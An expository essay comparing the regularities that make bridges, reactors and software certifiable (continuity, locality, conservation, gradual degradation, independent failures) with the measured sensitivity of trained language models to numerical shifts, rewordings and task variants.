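# Physical regularities that make engineered systems predictable, and how far trained neural networks have them

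## What engineers rely on when they predict that a system is safe

Bridges, reactors, aircraft and other engineered systems are predictable largely because matter behaves regularly. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge deck slightly further. Rusting steel usually loses strength over years, not overnight, and no machine puts out more energy than it holds or takes in. Engineers rely on such regularities when they argue, before anyone uses a system, that it will be safe in conditions they have never tried. Trained neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents, are also engineered systems, but their behaviour comes from training on data, and it is not obvious which of these regularities carry over to them.

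Engineers in many industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it for a given application in a given operating environment, so a case for flying an aircraft in temperate weather does not cover flying it in the desert. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

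In older practice, investigators studied accidents, and industries wrote down as rules the methods that would have prevented them. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, grants that this works well for building codes but objects that it draws only on past experience, a growing problem as new designs depart from earlier ones. A safety case adds an explicit explanation of why the evidence is sufficient for the particular system. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how much this improves safety and that critics see a risk of false assurance, though most practitioners think the method is effective.

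### Predicting what nobody has tested

A test shows what a system did under the test's conditions. The circumstances a system may meet are potentially infinite, as Rushby points out, but engineers have limited resources for exploring them. In predictive safety analysis, engineers try to address this by using a model of the system to work out, before it enters service, how it can fail and how often.

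The nuclear industry has a well-developed method for predicting whether a plant is safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes what inspectors should look for in a safety case. The analyst lists the faults that could start an accident and follows each one through the plant, assuming the worst single failure in the safety equipment and the least favourable starting state that the operating rules allow. The analyst then calculates the resulting radiation dose and compares it with a benchmark. For a person outside the site, the benchmark is 1 millisievert for a fault that would occur more than once in a thousand years, and 100 millisieverts for one that would occur between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. On high-hazard sites, the analyst typically follows chains of failures as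 rare as once in ten million years.

No operating record is long enough to establish such a figure, so analysts combine the failure rates of separate parts, many of which they can measure, and rely on a calculation of what the plant does after a failure. ONR's *Assurance of validity of data and models*, a guide for the same inspectors, therefore tells them to check that experiments have confirmed the calculation over the whole range in which the safety case uses it, and to look for a justification wherever the safety case goes beyond the tested range. The draft principles also rule out what the industry calls a cliff edge, where a small change in some condition leads to a disproportionately worse release.

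Many of these techniques began in chemical plants and oil refineries. Thomas (2017) recalls that the common causes of failure there were corroded pipes that fractured and valves that stuck. The techniques suit such failures because each has a location, a physical mechanism and a rate.

### Five regularities

A regularity is a general feature of how a system behaves that lets a few observations support conclusions about many untested conditions. Engineers of physical systems draw on at least five:

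- A conservation law keeps the total amount of some quantity, such as energy, fixed, and so limits what a system can do.
- Locality means that a change in one part directly affects only nearby or connected parts. A cracked step on a staircase does nothing to the roof.
- Continuity means that a small enough change in conditions produces only a small change in behaviour.
- Gradual degradation is decline towards failure slow enough for people to measure it and act before the failure occurs.
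- Failures are independent when the failure of one part leaves the probability of another part's failure unchanged.

### One steel bar, tested twice

Take a steel bar that rests on a support at each end and carries a load P at its middle. The middle sinks by

δ = PL³ / 48EI

where L is the distance between the supports, E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends only on the shape of the cross-section (for a rectangle of width b and height h it is bh³/12). Roylance (2000), in *Beam Displacements*, derives the formula in a few lines, and two of the regularities are already at work in them.

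The bar stays at rest, so its momentum does not change and the forces on it must balance. By symmetry, each support pushes up with P/2. Conservation of momentum and symmetry therefore determine the load on each support without any measurement. At a distance x from one end, up to the middle, the bending moment (the turning effect of the forces on that side) is Px/2. The next step relies on locality, because the curvature of the bar at any point depends only on the bending moment and the stiffness EI at that point. EI times the curvature therefore equals Px/2. Integrating once, with zero slope at the middle, gives a slope of (Px²/4 − PL²/16)/EI. Integrating again, with no sag at the support, gives a sag of PL³/(48EI) at the middle, where x = L/2.

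The benchmark problem *Simply-supported beam* describes a steel bar 1 metre long and 5 centimetres square, with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. It sags 0.2 millimetres under 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person. If an engineer tests the bar at 2,000 and 10,000 newtons and measures sags of 0.4 and 2.0 millimetres, the results agree with the formula. The engineer can also use them to check the material, by calculating its stiffness from the load, the sag and the bar's dimensions.

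The engineer can predict that the bar will sag 1.2 millimetres under 6,000 newtons without a third test. This prediction relies partly on continuity, but a continuous curve can pass through both measured points and still rise to any height between them. The engineer also needs a limit on how fast the sag can change with the load. Beam theory gives this limit as 0.2 millimetres per 1,000 newtons, as long as the steel springs back when the load comes off. The simple formula leaves out shear, which Roylance's fuller calculation includes, but shear adds less than one per cent to the sag of a bar this slender. The engineer therefore also knows roughly how wrong the formula is.

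The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) distinguishes physical products from programs by continuity. Because physical phenomena are continuous, engineers can test an artefact at a few points and draw wide conclusions about it, which limited testing of software rarely allows. The computer scientist David Parnas used the same contrast in 1985 to argue against missile-defence software.

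Above 10,000 newtons, the engineer is extrapolating. At about 14,000 newtons the sag passes 1/360 of the span. A floor that sags this much typically feels bouncy or cracks its plaster, according to LBCC's *Deflection in Simple Beams*. At about 21,000 newtons ordinary structural steel begins to bend permanently. The formula still gives a sag of 8 millimetres at 40,000 newtons, but the bar would no longer sag by that amount.

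Bridge engineers face the same choice when they test real structures. The *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (Alampalli, Frangopol and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes diagnostic tests, which use a small fraction of the design load to correct a model of the bridge, from proof tests, which apply loads at the level the design code specifies. A proof test is riskier (several bridges have collapsed during load tests), but the engineer doesn't have to extrapolate from lower loads.

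To predict whether the bar will still be safe in twenty years, which neither test measured, the engineer relies on gradual degradation. If rust takes 1 millimetre off every face, I falls by about 15 per cent and the sag under 10,000 newtons grows from 2.0 to nearly 2.4 millimetres. The engineer could detect that change by repeating the original test while the bar was still far from breaking. Alampalli and colleagues recommend using load tests this way on bridges, testing a new bridge before it opens and comparing later results with that record to track its loss of stiffness. They caution that seized bearings or frozen soil can stiffen a bridge on the day of the test, and an engineer who relied on that extra stiffness would overestimate how much load the bridge can carry. For important nuclear components, ONR wants a calculated rate of degradation and an estimate of the time between the first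 detectable damage and an unsafe state. The operator uses those two numbers to decide how often to inspect.

Locality means that several such bars under one floor interact only through whatever joins them, which keeps the interaction calculable. One of Roylance's examples is a beam on three supports with a total load of 150 units spread evenly along it. Because the beam is continuous over the middle support, that support carries about 94 units, compared with 75 if there were two separate beams end to end. Finding this load takes five equations for five unknowns, all of them about forces and positions at the supports.

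An engineer who counts on spare bars needs to know whether their failures are independent. Suppose either of two bars could hold up the floor alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million. Analysts multiply probabilities this way to estimate failure rates too low to observe. This is also the easiest step to get wrong, since a bad batch of steel or a fire could weaken both bars.

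### Where the regularities stop

Each of the five regularities holds only within limits. A conservation law always holds, but the bound it gives is reliable only if the engineer has counted everything that contributes to the total. Under a load of 10,000 newtons, the bent bar stores about 10 joules, so its bending can release no more than that, however the bar breaks. But the one-tonne weight on top of it would release about 10,000 joules by falling one metre.

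For practical purposes, continuity fails when a column buckles. A bar of the same cross-section, standing 3 metres tall and hinged at top and bottom, stays nearly straight under a downward load of up to about 114,000 newtons. A little more load makes it bow sideways and perhaps collapse, although the stress in the steel is still less than a fifth of what would deform it permanently. Tests at half that load would show nothing alarming. But in 1744 Leonhard Euler worked out the limit for a column of this kind, π²EI/L², and designers keep loads well below it.

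When steel fractures in a brittle way, engineers can't rely on gradual degradation to warn them, and in one accident they couldn't rely on the girders failing independently either. On 13 December 2000, all three steel girders under one span of the Hoan Bridge in Milwaukee fractured, two of them through their full depth of 3.05 metres. Hesse, Atadero and Mahmoud (2012), in *Approach-Span Failure of the Hoan Bridge as a Case Study*, report that the design and fabrication had met the codes of the time. The girders fractured because a connection between them and the bracing held the steel so tightly that it could not yield under overload, and it cracked without the warning that yielding gives. Because all three girders had the same connection detail, they offered much less protection than three independent supports would have. Engineers changed the code provisions afterwards.

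Engineers know many such limits, some from theory and some from past failures, and adjust their methods to them. Alampalli and colleagues, for example, would allow proof tests on concrete bridges at risk of brittle failure only in exceptional circumstances and with extra sensors. Engineers also cannot always make a full prediction. ONR acknowledges that data on disruptive failures of metal components in nuclear plants are so scarce that analysts often cannot calculate a plausible frequency and rely on established practice instead.

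### How a language model is trained and run

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each distinct token a number. The network then combines the tokens so far with a large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, in a long calculation that produces a probability for every token that might come next. The frontier system that Buhl and colleagues describe as an illustration has a trillion parameters. A training program, rather than a person, sets the parameters' values. It runs the network on real text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

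The measure of progress is the loss, the average error of the predictions:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token, given the tokens before it)

with the sum running over all N tokens of the text. A token to which the model had given a probability of one quarter adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the sum, and a token it had predicted with certainty adds nothing.

To produce an answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and a different token early on changes the input to every later step. Operators can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. In an agent, a surrounding program also passes parts of the output to tools, for instance to run code or send a message,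 and feeds the results back to the model.

After this first training, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. They train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the parameters that the model also uses for everything else. The finished model is a file of numbers, so a company can load it on thousands of machines at once. Unlike two steel bars from the same mill, the copies are identical and have the same flaws.

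Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI systems undermine nearly all the premises of a classical safety case. A classical case depends on engineers understanding how the components behave and on the same input giving the same output. Developers, however, discover what a language model can do only after training it, and its behaviour can change in kind with its size, its instructions or further fine-tuning. Researchers have nevertheless begun to draft safety cases for AI, using other assumptions in place of physical laws. But the steel bar is predictable in five different ways, each over its own range, and a system could lack one of these properties and have another. Which of them do language models have, and over what range of inputs, model sizes and later changes?

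## The 1985 argument that missile-defence software could not be trusted

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of the project, wanted a network of sensors and weapons that would detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down, with software directing all of it. David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, sat on the panel advising on the computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software. He does not object to weapons research or discuss the politics.

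### From continuous functions to programs

The argument starts with analog systems, such as electrical amplifiers, whose behaviour engineers can describe with continuous functions. Small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output, so these systems have no hidden surprises. Engineers design every component to stay within its normal range and work out the system's behaviour mathematically. They then need tests mainly to confirm that the components stay in range.

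This reasoning doesn't work for a discrete system, which jumps between separate states. But before computers, discrete systems had few states. A controller with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings, and an engineer can try them all. Engineers could also handle systems that were partly discrete and partly continuous, such as a circuit containing a few diodes, by listing the few discrete states and using continuous mathematics within each.

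Computer hardware has far too many states to test them all, but manufacturers build it from many copies of very small circuits. They can test one small circuit exhaustively and rely on its copies to behave the same way. Parnas observes that design errors in hardware are rare and usually appear in the parts that do not repeat.

Software has none of these advantages. Its behaviour is not continuous, programmers seldom have a reason to make it repetitive, and it has an enormous number of states. A program that reads just three 32-bit numbers has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, which would take 2.5 trillion years to try at a billion a second. Parnas concluded that software differed fundamentally from other engineering products and that better technology would not remove the difference.

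The National Research Council, which drew the same contrast between programs and physical products in 2007, gives an example from car electronics. If the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake while a rear window was moving, the airbags went off. Tests of the radio, the brake and the window separately, or of any two together, would have found nothing wrong. (Engineers caught the fault by simulating the design, and the maker did not have to recall any cars.)

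Taken alone, this argument would count against all large programs, including many that people use safely every day. Parnas attributes their safety to trial and error. Programmers spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and companies release it once new errors appear slowly enough. Repairs continue in the field. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

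Programmers could not have fixed missile-defence software by trial and error. Nobody could test it realistically before an attack, and a war lasting roughly an hour would leave no time for repairs. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. I think these problems are the stronger part of the case, because they explain why this program would be less trustworthy than other large ones.

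The Eastport Study Group, by contrast, advised the Pentagon office in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the computing and the battle-management software were feasible.

### How long a test would have to run

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much testing would be enough for the most demanding civil uses, which Parnas had not done. For critical systems in airliners, engineers most often quote a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

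Suppose that a program fails at random at some constant but unknown rate λ, and that the tester begins by treating every rate as equally plausible. At a rate λ, the chance of getting through t₀ hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λt₀), so a clean test makes low rates more plausible than high ones. Averaging over all the rates, weighted in this way, gives the probability that the program will run for a further t hours without failing:

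P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, P is one half, so to have even odds that the program will run another 10⁹ hours without failing, the tester must already have watched it do so for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it will last another 10⁹ hours is about one in a million.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, starts from a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-10⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of the software running in parallel would take 114,155 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. One failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

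Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

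The same arithmetic applies to physical components. Someone who knew nothing about steel and only watched a bar carry its load would need just as long to establish the same failure rate. Engineers avoid the wait because they have a theory of the bar and can test it under a much heavier load than it will carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an overload test is informative only if behaviour is continuous and the engineer knows which stress to increase. Programs usually fail on particular combinations of events, and often have no equivalent of a heavier load.

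They also reject building the same functions in hardware instead. If the functions are as complicated as before, design faults are as likely in the circuits as in the code. Complexity therefore accounts for some of the difficulty that Parnas attributed to discontinuity.

The limit also depends on how many inputs a system receives. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that a program receiving one input a day meets the same requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now simulate far more operation. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

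### Can continuity be restored?

De Millo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, challenged the premise that programs lie outside continuous mathematics. They proved that for any program, described as a rule for moving from one state to the next, there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on every legal state and is exactly as complex. They saw no reason in principle why engineers could not apply classical analysis to software. Their emphasis had changed since *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in which they and Perlis listed the absence of continuity among the obstacles to proving programs correct.

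However, the theorem is of little use to a tester. A program might return a million for 7,431 and 0 for every other whole number. A smooth curve can fit those outputs with a narrow spike at 7,431, and tests at 7,430 and 7,432 would both miss it. As with the steel bar, the tester also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) supplies one for some programs. It covers continuity and a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity, which requires the output to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Parnas's phrase "correspondingly small" is closer to this stronger property.

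Sorting a list of numbers has this property, with K equal to 1. If no number in the list moves by more than 0.1, no entry in the sorted list moves by more than 0.1 either, even if some of the numbers change places. Sorting programs are full of branches, the points at which a program does one thing or another depending on a condition, but a branch causes a jump only if its two sides give different outputs where the program switches between them. For example, both sides of the rule "if x is greater than 2, return x/2; otherwise return 11 − 5x" give 1 at x = 2, so the output does not jump there, and it never changes by more than five times the change in x. If the 11 were 12, the output would jump from 2 to 1 as x passed 2.

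Their software checks each branch in this way and then works outwards through the loops, with some help from a programmer. It proved 11 of 13 standard algorithms continuous and found the best possible K for nine of them. Dick Hamlet had argued in 2002 for bringing continuity into software testing. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, he concluded that testing for it automatically was impractical in programs with loops. Their method avoids this problem by analysing the program's text.

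If a program has a proven K, each test also limits how the program can behave on nearby inputs, which gives the tester much of the advantage the engineer has with the bar. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the proofs, suggests that ordinary testing works as well as it does because programmers naturally aim for continuity, even though nothing forces them to.

But the proofs cover small algorithms, and Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous. Even in their examples, some outputs can change abruptly. When one road in a network gets slightly longer, the length of the shortest route changes only slightly, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads. Missile defence depends on similar choices, such as whether to label an object a warhead or a decoy. The program has to switch from one label to the other somewhere,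 and close to that boundary a tiny change in the sensor reading can change the label.

### How critical software gets approved anyway

Regulators approve aircraft and reactors that depend on software, so they must be relying on something other than continuity or very long tests. As substitutes, Parnas recommended dividing a program into modules small enough to analyse completely and reasoning about it with mathematical logic, which can handle discontinuous behaviour. He also wanted programmers, before writing any code, to write down exactly what the whole program and each module must do. From 1977 he tried these methods on a real Navy program. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still running in 1985. He reported that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. The proofs of correctness he had seen by then were for programs of well under 500 lines.

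Aviation authorities rely heavily on a controlled development process. The standard for airborne software that Littlewood and Strigini discuss gives guidelines for good practice and documentation. It sets no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method could measure them with enough confidence. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight computers, although *Design for Validation* quotes one of their senior officials admitting that they could not fully verify its software.

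A good process does not guarantee that the next program will work. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent. The National Research Council likewise warns that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. It asks developers for something close to a safety case for each program, with evidence from both testing and analysis.

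Some engineers have defended the aviation standard by arguing that it makes no sense to demand a demonstration of one failure in 10⁹ hours when nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They would rather have the assessor admit how little confidence the evidence supports, so that the decision to accept the risk is made openly. Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. In the early 1990s, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let a safety case assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers had to meet any stricter requirement with separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes on the order of 10,000 failure-free trials, which is feasible. Relying on several programs written by different teams is more doubtful, because their failures may not be independent.

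A trained network lacks most of these substitutes. Its layers are similar in form, like the repeated parts of computer hardware, but training gives each layer different numbers, so testing one layer provides little evidence about the next. No programmer has assigned each task to its own module. Parnas considered a logical proof meaningless without a specification to prove the program against, and nobody has a complete specification of what a language model should write in reply to every possible request. Developers can still control the process by recording the training data, tracking versions and repeating tests, but this is the weakest of these forms of evidence.

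In one respect, though, a neural network is more like the steel bar than like the programs Parnas had in mind. Its calculation is mostly a chain of multiplications, additions and continuous curves, and a chain of continuous functions is itself continuous. The input text is made of separate tokens, and the program that picks the next token has to choose one, but between those two steps a small enough change in the numbers produces only a small change in the model's probabilities. Few large conventional programs have this property. Some networks are exceptions, such as models that send each token through only some of their parts, where the choice of parts can jump. How small the change must be depends on how steep the function is, which researchers have to measure for language models.

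## How language models respond to small changes in their input

A change to a language model's input can be small in three senses. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a researcher can shift those numbers by a billionth. A user can also reword a question without changing its meaning, such as by replacing "What is the capital of France?" with "Which city is France's capital?". Finally, a user can pose a variant of the same task, such as a sum about apples with new numbers in it. The network's calculation is continuous, but this bears directly only on the numerical shift. A rewording or a variant replaces whole tokens, which changes the embeddings by a large amount at once, and continuity alone doesn't limit how much the output then changes.

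### The Lipschitz constant

That limit is the K that Chaudhuri and colleagues found for some small algorithms. As a formula, a function f has a Lipschitz bound K if every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfies

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where the double bars stand for the size of a difference. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. For the steel bar, K is 0.2 millimetres per 1,000 newtons. The bar sagged 0.4 millimetres under 2,000 newtons, so under 6,000 newtons it can sag at most 0.8 millimetres more, which makes 1.2. It sagged 2.0 millimetres under 10,000 newtons, so under 6,000 it must sag at least 1.2. The two limits meet. If the engineer knew only that K was no more than 1 millimetre per 1,000 newtons, the same tests would allow anything from a sag of 4.4 millimetres to an upward bulge of 2. With no K, they would allow anything at all.

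Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers, and a usable K is hard to find for them. The layers run in sequence, so their bounds multiply. If each of 32 layers could increase a difference by 50%, the stack could increase it by a factor of more than 400,000, though few inputs would produce the worst case in every layer at once. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

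Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It multiplies the input by itself and, like x², gets steeper without limit as the input grows. Real embeddings are limited in size, and for such inputs *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a bound on attention's Lipschitz constant that grows with the square root of the text's length.

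Even a small K for the network would not make its choices continuous. A program that picks the highest-scoring answer has to jump somewhere, however smooth the scores are, just as Parnas's missile-defence program would have had to jump between "warhead" and "decoy". But a known K does tell the tester how far away the jump is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the safe distance as

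r = (top score − second score) / (√2 × K)

when Euclidean distance measures the changes. With scores of 5 and 3 and a K of 2, no change to the input smaller than about 0.71 can alter the choice. Researchers call such a distance a certificate. It guarantees that the answer is stable, and a model that is confidently wrong at one input will be just as wrong at every input within that distance.

### Shifts near the limit of the computer's precision

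In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, respond to small changes in their input. They used general-knowledge questions and harmful requests as prompts, 100 of each for Llama and 10 of each for GPT-OSS. For each prompt, they moved the embeddings in tiny steps along a sensitive direction. After every step, they recorded the vector that the model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens, and divided the change in that vector by the size of the step.

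The median ratio of output change to input change was zero for both models and both kinds of prompt, while the mean ranged from 2.63 × 10⁵ to 8.84 × 10⁶. Most steps left the output unchanged and a few made it jump, because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹² to 0.01 leaves 0.01. When a step is just large enough to move one number to the next value the computer can store, later layers can enlarge the difference. A jump of 10⁻⁴ after a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a ratio of 10⁷.

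Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the size of the shift:

- In the constant regime, rounding removes the shift and the output stays identical to the last bit. For one prompt they examined closely, this held up to about 10⁻¹⁰.
- In the chaotic regime, rounding errors dominate, and the response is about equally large whichever way the embeddings move.
- In the signal-dominated regime, which includes shifts of 0.1, the response follows the real slope of the function.

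The same pattern appeared with 16-bit and 64-bit numbers, at coarser and finer scales.

The measured changes in the middle regime were smaller than the name "chaotic" suggests. The vector's largest drift over a whole sweep was between 0.0001 and 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt type, the top token's average and smallest leads over the second token during the sweep agreed to four decimal places. In the fourth, the average lead was 0.535 and the smallest was 0.504.

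Islam and colleagues also ran one prompt many times with a little random noise and averaged the results, so that the rounding errors cancelled out. Their estimate of the slope then fell from above 900 to about 600, close to the 615 they had calculated for the function itself. The ratios in the millions therefore come mostly from rounding errors, although the function itself is still steep at that prompt. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical errors also explain many failures in teams of AI agents, but they did not run any agents to check.

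Tiny shifts in a model's input embeddings can change its top-scoring token when two tokens are almost tied. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one token normally scores clearly above the rest. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embeddings until the top two tokens had nearly equal scores, then tested a grid of about 40,000 points around that position, each 10⁻¹⁰ from the next. The top token differed between about 16 per cent of neighbouring points, and the grid broke up into about 800 separate patches. A tester could not predict the top token at one point from the top tokens around it. However, Islam and colleagues had to construct this tie, and their experiment did not measure how often ties occur in ordinary text.

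In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran small models, mostly of 1 to 7 billion parameters, twice on identical hardware. They always took the most probable token and changed only the 16-bit format used to store the numbers. Between 49 and 100 per cent of the answers differed somewhere in their text. With one model, 59 of 100 answers to school maths problems diverged. At the token where they split, the top token's median lead was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. For comparable prompts whose answers agreed, the median lead was about 5.9. Because an answer contains many tokens, a tie or near-tie can occur at many points.

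Outputs that differ in wording often give the same result. Du and colleagues tested programs written by another of the models, Qwen2.5-3B. Only 26 per cent of the programs matched word for word across the two formats, but 98 per cent gave the same result. The model was less stable on maths problems, where changing the format switched 19 per cent of its final answers between right and wrong.

Rounding error is also partly predictable. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) estimates how much error each layer adds and how much later layers can multiply it. In all 18 runs on GPT-2, a small older model, higher estimates went with larger measured errors.

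Small differences can also build up when a model repeatedly takes in its own output. A difference of 10⁻¹⁵ that doubles at each step grows to about 1 after 50 steps. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied loops in which a model reads a weighted average of its possible next tokens instead of a single chosen token. Depending on the settings, the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically. Changing only how the computer grouped the calculations changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Ordinary text generation is a different system, because it picks one token at a time and its context keeps growing. But the experiment shows that the same smooth network can be very sensitive to tiny differences or barely affected by them, depending on how it is run.

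### The same question in other words

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on factual questions and maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13, paraphrased each question several times, and automatic checks discarded any paraphrases whose meaning seemed to have drifted. The researchers had the models answer deterministically so that random draws would not affect the results.

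Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models the answers to up to 23 per cent of the questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. The average changes less than the individual answers because the switches partly cancel. If 10 questions in 100 go from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy does not change. Some of the measured instability may come from imperfect paraphrases, since human annotators agreed that the questions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs they checked. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026.

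Companies also use language models to grade other models' answers, and rewording the instructions can change the grade for the same answer. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five wordings of each grading instruction. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.89 when a model repeated the same wording. Across different wordings, it fell to 0.24 by their headline figure, or 0.40 as an average over the tasks they list separately. People who graded with the same set of wordings reached 0.80. The models were more consistent when they checked an answer against evidence (0.69) than when they rated open-ended answers (0.28).

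Subasic and colleagues found that wordings closer in meaning did not tend to produce more similar verdicts (the correlation was −0.11). This may mean that a model's response to a new wording is hard to predict from its response to a similar one. However, nearly all their wordings scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for similarity, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

Rewording does not always have a measurable effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to rescue first in scenes such as a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Many models chose the dog, often after writing in their reasoning that people and animals come before property. The researchers edited that reasoning in three Qwen models and let them continue. Removing the rule lowered the share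 of such choices by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, but rewording it did not lower the share. Here the models responded to the rule's meaning. However, the study measured overall rates, which could stay level even if individual choices switched, as they did in Faghih's tests.

### Variants of an easy task

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested repeated tries and variants together in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family starts from one task that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Three variants change the names, clause order or picture layout, which keeps the logic and difficulty the same but may change the correct answer. They ran 18 models six times on every prompt and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all 16 tries in a family right, with four tries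 at each prompt.

The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single tries correctly. Their average for all 16 tries was 85.8 per cent, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. If every try had an independent 3 per cent chance of failing, the figure would be much lower:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The failures must therefore cluster, and the published scores show that they do so mainly across repeated tries at the same prompt. If the tries were independent, a model would get all four tries at a prompt right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The top five models averaged nearly 96 per cent, so a model that gets a prompt right once will usually get it right again. Failures hardly cluster across the different prompts in a family. Multiplying the four-try scores as if the prompts were independent predicts that a model would get every prompt in a family right about 83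 per cent of the time, not far below the actual 85.8 per cent. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had exactly one failing prompt.

A tester who repeats a prompt learns a lot about that prompt but little about similar ones. Two tests of the steel bar are enough to predict the results between them, but a model can pass three versions of a task on every try and still fail the fourth. The failures are not simply random, since in one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries and the other three variants a total of 11 times.

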